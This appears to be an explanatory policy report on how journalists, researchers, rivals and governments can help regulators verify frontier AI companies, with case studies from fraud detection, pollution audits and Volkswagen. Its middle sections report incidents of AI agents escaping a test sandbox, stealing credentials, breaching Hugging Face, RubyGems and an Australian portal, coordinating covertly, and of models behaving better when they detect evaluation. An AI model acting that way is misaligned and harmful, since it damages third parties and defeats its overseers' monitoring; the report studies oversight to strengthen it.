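# Outside Verification of AI Companies: Journalists, Academics, Nonprofits, Rivals and Foreign Governments as Sources for Regulators

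## What is the idea, and what do regulators need to know?

Outside verification of AI companies means that people who work for neither the company nor its regulator check what the company does and what it says about itself. It mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The agencies that oversee them are mostly small and new to the field. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts only nine dedicated AI regulators among the bodies it covers; most of the others are older agencies that have added AI to their remit. These agencies depend heavily on what the companies tell them.

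One proposed remedy is to rely on outsiders who already have their own reasons to scrutinize AI companies. Journalists want stories, academics want publishable findings, and nonprofits want to advance their causes. A rival company can gain customers when a competitor's product turns out to be unsafe, and a foreign government has its own citizens and security to protect. All five are third parties, neither the company under examination nor the regulator responsible for it. If they bring their findings to the regulator, it can use its few staff to follow up reports and leave most of the searching to others. Political scientists call this fire-alarm oversight, in which the authority waits for outsiders to report problems before acting, as opposed to police-patrol oversight, in which it inspects on its own initiative.

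The case for the proposal is strongest where the five groups have different motives and different evidence. A company might win over a journalist with exclusive access or a university laboratory with a grant, but those favors do not work on a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. If each group alone would miss a given violation 70 percent of the time (an invented figure), and their chances of missing it are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so together they catch about 83 percent of violations. If all five depend on the same evidence, such as a log that only the company holds, they fail together and catch about 30 percent, no more than one group would alone. Whether the proposal works depends largely on which case is closer to reality, and that varies with the kind of information.

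*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) uses game theory to model investigative journalism as a substitute for rules in an industry that lacks them. Developers decide whether to pay the extra cost of a safe product, users decide whether to adopt it, and media investigate the developers and tell users what they find. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds regulators as players. It finds that when commentators can investigate developers accurately, regulators stop investing properly in their own checks. The commentators' accuracy depends on whether being right improves their reputation. These results come from simulated populations, but they point to a real risk that a regulator that relies on outsiders for long enough will lose the ability to tell when they are wrong.

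### Detection, verification and enforcement

Detection means noticing a sign that something may be wrong. Verification means establishing, with evidence others can rely on, whether a claim about a company is true. Enforcement means using legal power to compel information, order a change or punish a violation. Not all writers divide the terms this way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for instance, uses "verification" to mean detecting parties that break a rule, and treats penalizing or stopping them as a separate step.

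Outsiders can take over much of the detection, since a reporter, a security researcher or the victim of a hack needs no permission to notice a problem. How much verification they can take over depends on their access. To confirm that a released model gives dangerous answers, they need only black-box access, which lets them send the model inputs and read its outputs without seeing its internals or training. To establish what the company knew about those answers, they would need something closer to employee-like access, which is similar to what the company's own risk staff have. Enforcement stays with governments, because newspapers can embarrass a company and customers can leave it, but neither can force it to hand over a document. A foreign government can do so only where its own law applies.

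Several devices could make outside verification more dependable:

- An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body with a government license that judges whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.
- AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are a proposed four-step scale of how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can justify.
- An attestation is a signed statement that something is so, or, in computing, hardware-backed proof of which program ran on which machine.
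- A safe harbor is a promise in law or contract that good-faith researchers will not face a lawsuit or a ban for testing a system.

Outsiders also need somewhere to report their findings. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found that the United States had no clear government hub for voluntary reports on what AI models can do. It also noted that someone who prompts a model to infer nuclear secrets, to prove that it can, may risk prosecution under the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed legal protection for companies that report on themselves, and funding for government staff to analyze and respond to reports. The regulator would still have to sort incoming reports by urgency and credibility before investigating them.

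### Where the idea comes from

The proposal grew out of the narrower question of how an AI developer can prove that it keeps its promises. Miles Brundage and a large group of colleagues addressed that question in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They proposed third-party audits, exercises in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, bounties for reports of bias and safety problems, and shared records of incidents. They also proposed technical measures such as audit trails and secure hardware, and asked governments to fund computing power for academics so that people outside industry could test companies' claims. The developer they describe wants to earn outsiders' trust.

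*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung et al., 2023) focuses on scrutiny by outsiders. Its ASPIRE framework sets six conditions for useful scrutiny: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. Both papers deal mainly with auditors, researchers and civil society, who usually need some cooperation from the company to do thorough work. Journalists with leaked documents, rivals and foreign governments don't need that cooperation, which makes them attractive as additional sources, although a rival's motives are also a reason to doubt what it reports.

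### What a regulator needs to know

Regulators need to know much more than how a chatbot answers questions. Frontier developers also use models in their own operations, including unreleased ones. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect these internally used models to usually be more capable than those available to the public, and note that they may run with fewer safeguards. The table lists the main kinds of information regulators need and how much of each outsiders can get without the company's help.

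| What the regulator needs to know | How outsiders can learn it | What they work from | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior of released models | See | Black-box tests and users' experience | Rare failures; behavior with safeguards off |
| Incidents | See some, infer others | Victims' logs; traces on public websites | Anything that stays inside the company's network |
| Internal deployment | Need inside access | Occasional leaks | Which models run, on what tasks, with what permissions |
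| Security | Infer in part | Known breaches; weaknesses visible from the internet | Internal controls, near misses, ignored alerts |
| Training and computing power | Infer in part | Data centers, chip purchases, electricity use | What the company trained, on what data and how |
| Safety decisions | Need inside access | Accounts by current and former staff | Who knew of a risk and why they accepted it |
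| Compliance with published commitments | See in part | Missing, late or thin documents | Whether staff ran the promised tests properly |

Failures to meet published commitments are the easiest for outsiders to detect, because anyone can notice a missing document. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI scores companies on how much they make public. Of the six companies it has scored every year, Meta and OpenAI held the top two places in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025. Meta released no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4. Google was so late with its Gemini 2.5 documents that British lawmakers questioned it about its public promises to release them. Outsiders caught both lapses without inside access, but missing documents also leave them with less evidence for judging the model itself.

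### What companies must already report

Three US states have passed laws on reporting by frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027; Arnold and Llerena, writing in July 2026, count Illinois's SB 315 among the existing state laws. All three require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. The definition has four categories, and three of them apply only after someone has come to harm:

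- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or bodily injury;
- loss of control of a model, with the same result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

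California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and New York gives them 72 hours. The reports can be thin. Arnold and Llerena observe that the laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. California also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use. Those summaries are the only state requirement that covers the "internal deployment" row of the table. Some states restrict what their agencies may do with such material. Arnold and Llerena consider it much less useful if it stays in a state office in Illinois and never reaches federal officials with the expertise to act on it.

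A legal duty to report does not guarantee compliance, either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting elsewhere, such as for adverse reactions to vaccines. It suggests pairing mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from the businesses and people who use their models, which would bring outsiders into the reporting system.

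The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to notify the European Commission of those models, evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2, 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office already buys outside help for this work. METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, has a contract to support the office's methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of an AI system.

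The US federal government gets its information in a less settled way. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. Little is known about what officials learn from their access, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Access tied to a release date also gives officials no view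 of models that a company never intends to release, such as the one behind the year's best-known AI incident.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face is a public platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model built only for internal use. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. They ran in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The sandbox's one opening was Artifactory, a package service hosted internally by OpenAI, through which agents could install software packages.

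OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence of events. On July 8 agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and reached the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. On July 10 one agent found 14 users' login credentials in a public dataset. The next day another agent uploaded a dataset built to make Hugging Face's servers disclose their own secrets when they processed it. By July 13 agents had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

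Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion, which its own AI-assisted monitoring flagged. Its staff used other AI tools to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. They reported it to law enforcement and, on July 16, told the public in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They could tell that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but not which model had powered it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems, and on July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own logs. Identifying the attacker required both companies' records.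 OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on July 21.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff decided the test could continue. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI's responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of Artifactory. They took that installation offline, closed several holes and resumed cyber tests on July 7, the day before agents exploited a different flaw. These events belong in the table's rows on security and safety decisions. No journalist, academic or rival could have seen them from outside, so a regulator would have needed access or a leak to learn of them.

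Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to disclose the breach. They find that the three harm-based categories in the state definition do not apply, because nobody was killed or injured and the damage was small. The remaining category is deception. The agents got around their developer's restrictions, but whether they deceived anyone is debatable, since they may simply have used every means available to finish the task. The exception for tests designed to elicit the behavior probably does not help OpenAI, because the test was meant to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must show "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object to the rule's design because a company has to settle contested questions about deception and risk before it knows whether to report, even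 though the purpose of a report is to gather the facts that would settle them.

In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) wrote that the public knew of that summer's hacking incidents only because the companies had chosen to reveal them, and that no independent institution would have found them. They urged Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, which would establish licensed IVOs. Freedman runs Fathom, an organization that promotes such bodies. Their description fits the incidents that Anthropic disclosed after searching its own records, in which its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing. It fits the attack on Hugging Face less well, because Hugging Face detected the attack and reported it publicly before OpenAI knew of its own role. Their claim is stronger for the cause of that attack, which Hugging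 Face could not have established alone.

Once the facts were public, governments could use powers they already had. In the last week of August, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, examine records of the agents' actions. METR (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated over the unsanctioned message board. The review gave outsiders much better evidence than they had before, but OpenAI partly controlled its terms. According to Redwood Research, redactions removed information that the reviewers thought important, and checking OpenAI's own report was not part of their task.

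### RubyGems and the Australian health portal

OpenAI said on July 28 that it had so far found no other activity of comparable severity or scale. More cases came out in September, several of them found by outsiders. On September 4 a group led by the Nightingale Collective published its study of DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German website for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the group found about 17,000 posts by AI agents there and rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. On September 5 OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behavior. OpenAI may have known about the agents for some time. Fortune (2026) reports that they stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the wiki, and the researchers inferred that employees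 had found out and shut them down.

A week later researchers traced a May attack on RubyGems, a public service that distributes code packages for the Ruby programming language, to OpenAI's agents. The attack came two months before the Hugging Face breach. Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026) reports hundreds of malicious packages on May 11 alone. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) reports more than 2,000 for the month and adds that the agents ran their own code on the servers of RubyDoc, a related documentation site. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the researchers also accused the agents of trying to steal API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services. OpenAI confirmed that the agents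 were its own and said they had used RubyGems to reach the internet for "benign tasks". The tasks may well have been benign, but that does not answer the accusation about the methods. Outsiders detected the attack and correctly identified the company behind it from public traces, but only four months after it happened.

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past an access restriction on the government's Medicare statistics portal on June 18. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files, although the government does not believe it reached personal information. OpenAI discovered the breach itself on August 11 while reviewing its models' past activity. It told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public mailbox for vulnerability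 reports, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Staff checked that mailbox once a day, and Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* reports that the responsible minister heard only on September 17. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay.

Transluce, an independent research laboratory, was meanwhile searching the public records of urlquery.net, a free service for scanning web addresses that the agents had used to get around access limits. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that Transluce found attempts in May and June to hack a University of New Mexico digital library, the data site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. All three were minor. At the Australian institute,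 a firewall blocked the agents from fetching a public file, which they then got from a server meant for testing. But OpenAI's own review uncovered the most serious of the Australian cases, the Medicare breach. Transluce warned that its picture might be incomplete because on June 14 agents had tried to register a urlquery.net account, which would have let them make their scans private.

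## When have outsiders caught what regulators missed?

Regulators in other industries have relied on outsiders for decades, and researchers have measured the results for accounting fraud and industrial pollution. Political scientists who studied the US Congress developed the theory behind the practice.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

In the early 1980s, critics commonly complained that Congress neglected to supervise the federal agencies it had created. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, answered that Congress did supervise them, but with less effort than its critics expected. In the paper's terms, a legislature runs "police patrols" when it reads agency documents, commissions studies, makes field visits and holds hearings. It relies on "fire alarms" when it gives citizens and interest groups the means to monitor agencies, such as access to information,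 the right to challenge an agency's decisions in court, and help in organizing.

Legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms. A patrol spends much of its time on decisions that harm nobody, and because it can examine only a sample, it misses some that do. An alarm directs legislators to a decision that has upset someone, and the people who raised it have already done the searching. Legislators who fix the problem earn those people's gratitude, while few voters reward them for correcting a violation that nobody had noticed.

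Magazinnik's MIT lecture slides, *The Bureaucracy*, list the three assumptions behind the argument: Congress can choose between the two kinds of oversight, its members want credit and reelection, and agencies act as its agents. The last two fit AI regulation poorly. A legislator seeking reelection can ignore a violation that no voter notices, but a safety regulator can't, because the people at risk from a stolen or badly controlled model may not know they should complain. An AI company is also not its regulator's agent, since the regulator did not create it and does not set its budget.

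Magazinnik also presents an objection from the political scientist Rachel Potter, who argues that agencies respond to the procedures a legislature imposes and can turn them to their own advantage. A company can do the same, for instance by publishing less once it learns that outsiders are checking its documents for lapses.

### When is an interested party's report worth believing?

People who raise alarms usually want something, so they may lie. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) models this problem with game theory. An agency proposes a new policy, and a legislature must accept it or keep the existing one without knowing exactly what the proposal would do. An informant who does know tells the legislature, truthfully or not, that the proposal is better or worse for it than the existing policy. A verifier then reveals the truth with probability v. An informant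 caught lying receives a penalty t, so the expected penalty for lying is t × v. The legislature can also spend resources on its own investigation before it decides.

Lupia and McCubbins derive four conditions that help the legislature learn from such a report:

- the informant pays a penalty for lying;
- someone with inside knowledge takes a visibly costly action, which shows how much the matter is worth to them;
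- the informant probably wants the same outcome as the legislature;
- someone may check the report.

Except in extreme cases, none of these four conditions is necessary or sufficient by itself for the legislature to learn from the informant. If all four are missing, the legislature can learn nothing.

*Who Controls?* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994), a second article from that year, gives an example in which an informant gets $11 if the legislature rejects a proposal, $19 if it accepts proposal X and $24 if it accepts proposal Y. A false endorsement therefore gains the informant $8 for X and $13 for Y. A $10 penalty deters the lie about X but not the lie about Y, so the legislature knows that any endorsement it hears is either true or about Y. The example assumes that liars always pay the penalty. If checks exposed only half of all lies, the expected penalty would drop to $5 and the informant would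 lie about both proposals. In this model, doubling the chance of exposure deters lying as much as doubling the fine does, and a regulator that cannot check claims gains little by threatening to punish false ones.

In *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, a comment on the model, Bawn (1994) observed that interest groups usually hold more extreme preferences than the authority they report to. Legislators answer to varied constituencies and settle on compromises, while the groups win or lose outright from a decision. A nonprofit that wants to halt AI development and a company that wants a competitor's launch delayed would both like the regulator to step in more often than it would choose to. The regulator therefore can't rely much on shared goals and has to look at the other three conditions. Hugging Face took a costly action when it announced its own breach. The admission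 could have driven users away, which made the report more believable.

Biased informants also leave some problems unreported. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, give the example of students, who complain about unexpectedly low grades but not about unexpectedly high ones. Similarly, users of an AI model have good reason to complain when it refuses a harmless request, but little when it grants one it should have refused. Informants can also raise too many alarms. Cameron and Gordon describe a model of appeals courts in which a judge with extreme views dissents so often that the higher court stops paying attention.

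Their own model is of elections, in which a challenger has a strong motive to expose the incumbent's failures. They conclude that a challenger's accusations can tell voters a great deal if voters can verify them very easily. Otherwise the incumbent can call the accusations fake, and voters will often disregard them. A rival AI company is in much the same position as the challenger.

Other theorists disagree about how well alarms work overall. Lohmann and Hopenhayn (1998), in *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk*, argue that decisions become biased and inconsistent when the signals are crude and the regulated field is complex, as is the case with AI. Epstein and O'Halloran (1995), in *A Theory of Strategic Oversight*, are more optimistic. In their model, lobbyists who pursue their own ends still help Congress oversee agencies, and even the threat of an alarm can win concessions. But those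 concessions go to the group that made the threat, so if an AI company bought off a critic this way, the regulator might never hear about the problem.

### Who reveals corporate fraud?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied who exposes fraud. They started with 2,171 American securities class actions from 1996 to 2004 and kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed suits that judges had dismissed, settlements below $3 million and other weak cases, which left 216. These are alleged frauds, because the companies settled and almost never admitted wrongdoing.

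For each case, they read about 800 news articles to find out who had started the chain of events that exposed the fraud. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credit the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for exposing it. At least two people coded each case independently, and the researchers recoded the whole set a year later. As a check, they looked at share prices, which fell by an average of 20 percent in the two days around the moment of exposure they had identified.

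About 30 percent of the frauds came out through the company itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table gives the shares for the other 152 and adds the nearest equivalent for AI companies. The shares come from Dyck, Morse and Zingales's September 2009 manuscript of the article.

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases | Nearest equivalent for AI companies |
|---|---|---|
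| Employees | 17% | Current and former staff |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% | Short sellers of listed developers, such as Google's parent Alphabet |
| Financial analysts | About 14% | Analysts who cover listed developers |
| Journalists | 13% | Journalists |
| Regulators of other matters, such as the company's industry | 13% | Privacy and cybersecurity agencies |
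| Auditors | 10.5% | Evaluators whom the company lets in |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% | AI regulators |
| Shareholders | 3% | Investors |
| Plaintiffs' lawyers | 3% | Lawyers for people harmed by AI |

An earlier version, Dyck, Morse and Zingales's 2007 working paper, has different figures: 19 percent for employees, 16 percent for industry regulators, 14 percent each for journalists and auditors, and 6 percent for the SEC. In both versions the SEC, which has the main legal responsibility for securities fraud, found few of the cases.

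This is good evidence that regulators need information from other people, but weaker evidence for relying on the particular outsiders in the AI proposal. Of the five groups, only journalists revealed a large share of the cases. Academics, nonprofits, rivals and foreign governments together account for at most the roughly 5 percent of cases missing from the table. The journalists' share may be too high, because Dyck and his coauthors credited a news organization when its story named no source for the discovery. A secret tip from an employee would therefore count as the journalist's own work.

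The manuscript also tests what motivates people to come forward. A potential informant with a financial incentive was 23 percentage points more likely to be the one who revealed a fraud, and one with a career incentive was 11.5 points more likely. One without direct access to inside information was 15 points less likely. Giving more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements eliminated this last effect and raised the media's share of detections to 24 percent. The manuscript infers that the difficulty of finding information stops mattering when the stakes are high. This may not hold for AI companies. A listed company has to publish accounts that a determined reporter can scrutinize, but no such accounts exist for a model that a developer uses only internally.

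Financial rewards made employees more likely to reveal fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees revealed 41 percent of frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Those who won such cases received an average of $46.7 million. But 82 percent of the employees who gave their names said they had been fired, quit under pressure or seen their jobs change significantly. Whether rewards would work as well for AI staff depends on how whistleblower programs are designed.

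Reputation was a weaker motive, except for journalists. Those who broke a fraud story were more likely to move to a better job than comparable colleagues at the same publication. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost its business, compared with about 15 percent when the fraud came out some other way. Yet auditors' share of detections rose from 6 to 24 percent after the scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, when a new auditing standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. The new standard probably helped, but the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also gave auditors a reason to be more careful.

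All these figures leave out the frauds that nobody discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses Andersen's collapse to estimate how many there are. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers searched them for frauds like Enron's. The paper counts only frauds that began before this scrutiny, and assumes that fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies. Earlier research supports that assumption, because it found no difference in quality between Andersen's audits and those of other firms.

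Let F be the fraction of companies that commit fraud, d the usual chance that a fraud is exposed, and a that chance under the extra scrutiny. The observed rate of exposed fraud is F × d among ordinary companies and F × a among Andersen's former clients. Dividing the first rate by the second gives d/a. Because a is at most 1, d is at most d/a. The best estimate of this ratio is 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45, and different definitions of misconduct give values from 0.29 to 0.52. On the best estimate, at least two in three frauds normally go undetected, and about 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in any given year.

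American public companies are among the most closely watched organizations, with mandatory audits, a well-established regulator, and analysts and short sellers who scrutinize them for a living. If this much fraud escapes all that scrutiny, a handful of outside groups with less access will probably miss a good deal of what happens inside AI companies.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, private auditors checked industrial plants, but their reports were unreliable. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit,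 or a little under $500. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and her colleagues ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly put about half of the plants under a new system, which changed four things:

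- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

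Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system reduced the rate by 23 percentage points, to about 6 percent. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They faced the greatest risk from accurate reports, because the regulator saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

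The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed, though other evidence in the study suggests that the accuracy bonuses helped on their own. The changes also depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers if nobody repeated the measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still attract customers if auditors were not assigned at random. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, the repeat visits raised the chance of verification, v, and the second-year pay formula added a penalty, t.

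Duflo and her colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. AI has a similar conflict of interest, because developers can choose which evaluators to let in. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy, because a regulator would have to get a second team into the company to test the same model under the same conditions. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that being an outsider does not make an auditor honest, since the same audit firms told the truth or not depending on who paid them and whether anyone checked their work.

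### The Volkswagen emissions case

The Volkswagen case began unintentionally, when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit that studies vehicle emissions, wanted to show European regulators that clean diesel cars were possible. Its researchers knew that diesel cars in Europe gave off far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog, on the road than in official laboratory tests. They expected the versions sold in the United States to be cleaner because American limits were stricter, so they wanted to measure those.

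The ICCT hired a team at West Virginia University that specialized in portable analyzers, which sample a car's exhaust while it drives. The study cost about $50,000, according to most press accounts. In 2013 the team tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 on California roads, and drove the Passat to Seattle and back. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator, also tested the cars in its own laboratory.

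Both Volkswagens met the limit in the laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The team at first suspected a mistake in its own work, but the BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the same roads, which made faulty equipment unlikely. The university's report, published in May 2014, established that the two cars polluted far too much in normal driving, but the road data could not show whether the cause was a defect, unusual conditions or a deliberate trick.

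CARB and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then took over the investigation. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began to recall nearly 500,000 cars in the United States for a software update. In May 2015 CARB tested updated cars and found that they still polluted too much on the road. CARB's engineers then devised special laboratory tests to find out why, and Volkswagen could not explain the results.

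The regulators finally told Volkswagen that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models until it gave an adequate explanation. Without certification, it could not sell the cars in the United States. On September 3, 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed a "defeat device", software that recognized an official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and fully turned on the emission controls only during the test. The EPA announced the violation on September 18. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017, it agreed to plead guilty to U.S. criminal charges and pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

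Anyone with the right equipment could have repeated the road tests, and the ICCT could publish the results without permission. But only a regulator could keep the 2016 models off the market, and that threat led Volkswagen to admit cheating, 16 months after the university's report. The European Commission's own research center had also found excessive diesel emissions on the road by 2011, but European authorities did not uncover the defeat device.

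### Do AI companies fit the pattern?

Outsiders succeeded in the Volkswagen case because they could lawfully measure something that mattered, had a reason to report it and could turn to an authority with the power to act. The audits of plants in Gujarat met the same conditions once the experiment had given auditors a reason to report honestly. The fraud cases fit these conditions less well, since false accounts are harder to check than exhaust. Outside checks on AI companies meet some of the conditions much better than others.

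Measurement is the hardest part. The American limit for the Volkswagens was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, and anyone with an analyzer could tell whether a car exceeded it. Most of what an AI regulator wants to know has no such unit. A tester can show that a released model answers a dangerous question, but can't compare the danger with a legal limit, because no law sets one. Dates are an exception. Once both dates were public, anyone could work out how long OpenAI took to tell the Australian government about the health portal breach.

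The defeat device also shows how test results can mislead. The road tests exposed Volkswagen because the cars' software did not detect that they were tests. Some AI models can recognize that they are being evaluated, and may behave better as a result. For AI, the closest equivalent to a road test is evidence from ordinary use, such as the posts that OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki or the malicious packages they uploaded to RubyGems.

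The law allows outsiders to do some of this work. The West Virginia team didn't need Volkswagen's permission to drive its cars. Researchers can similarly buy access to released AI models, although the companies' terms of use restrict some kinds of testing. Researchers can also search public records, as Transluce did with urlquery.net. But outsiders can't buy access to models that a company keeps for itself, such as the research model involved in the Hugging Face breach.

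People with a motive to investigate are easier to find than people with access to evidence, and those with the strongest motives often lack that access. Victims of attacks by AI agents want to know who attacked them, and several research groups have shown that they will spend time tracing such attacks. Employees ranked first in the table on corporate fraud because they came across evidence through their work, and no outside group of AI researchers has a comparable view of a developer's internal decisions.

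Some governments have authorities that can act. The European Commission comes closest to CARB's position, because it can now test models itself and restrict their sale. The US Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June had a similar effect, but it relied on export controls, which Congress did not design for following up outsiders' reports about safety.

Legal power would not have been enough against Volkswagen, either. The company answered the university's findings with a plausible explanation and a recall. Because CARB had its own laboratory and engineers who could design new tests, it found that the recall had not worked. A regulator without these resources would have had little reason to keep the case open after December 2014.

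## What can journalists and insiders reveal?

Journalists who investigate AI companies depend heavily on employees, the group that ranked first in the study of corporate fraud. Companies keep test results, internal warnings and records of who approved what on their own systems, so reporters usually learn of them from current or former staff, leaked documents, or lawsuits whose filings make internal messages public.

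Insiders often need reporters too. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries, at least 90 percent of whom worked for the organization they exposed. Half first reported the problem internally. By their final report, at least 83 percent had gone outside the organization, to a regulator, a court or the press. So by the time an outsider hears of a problem, the company often knows who complained.

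### How does a newsroom check a claim?

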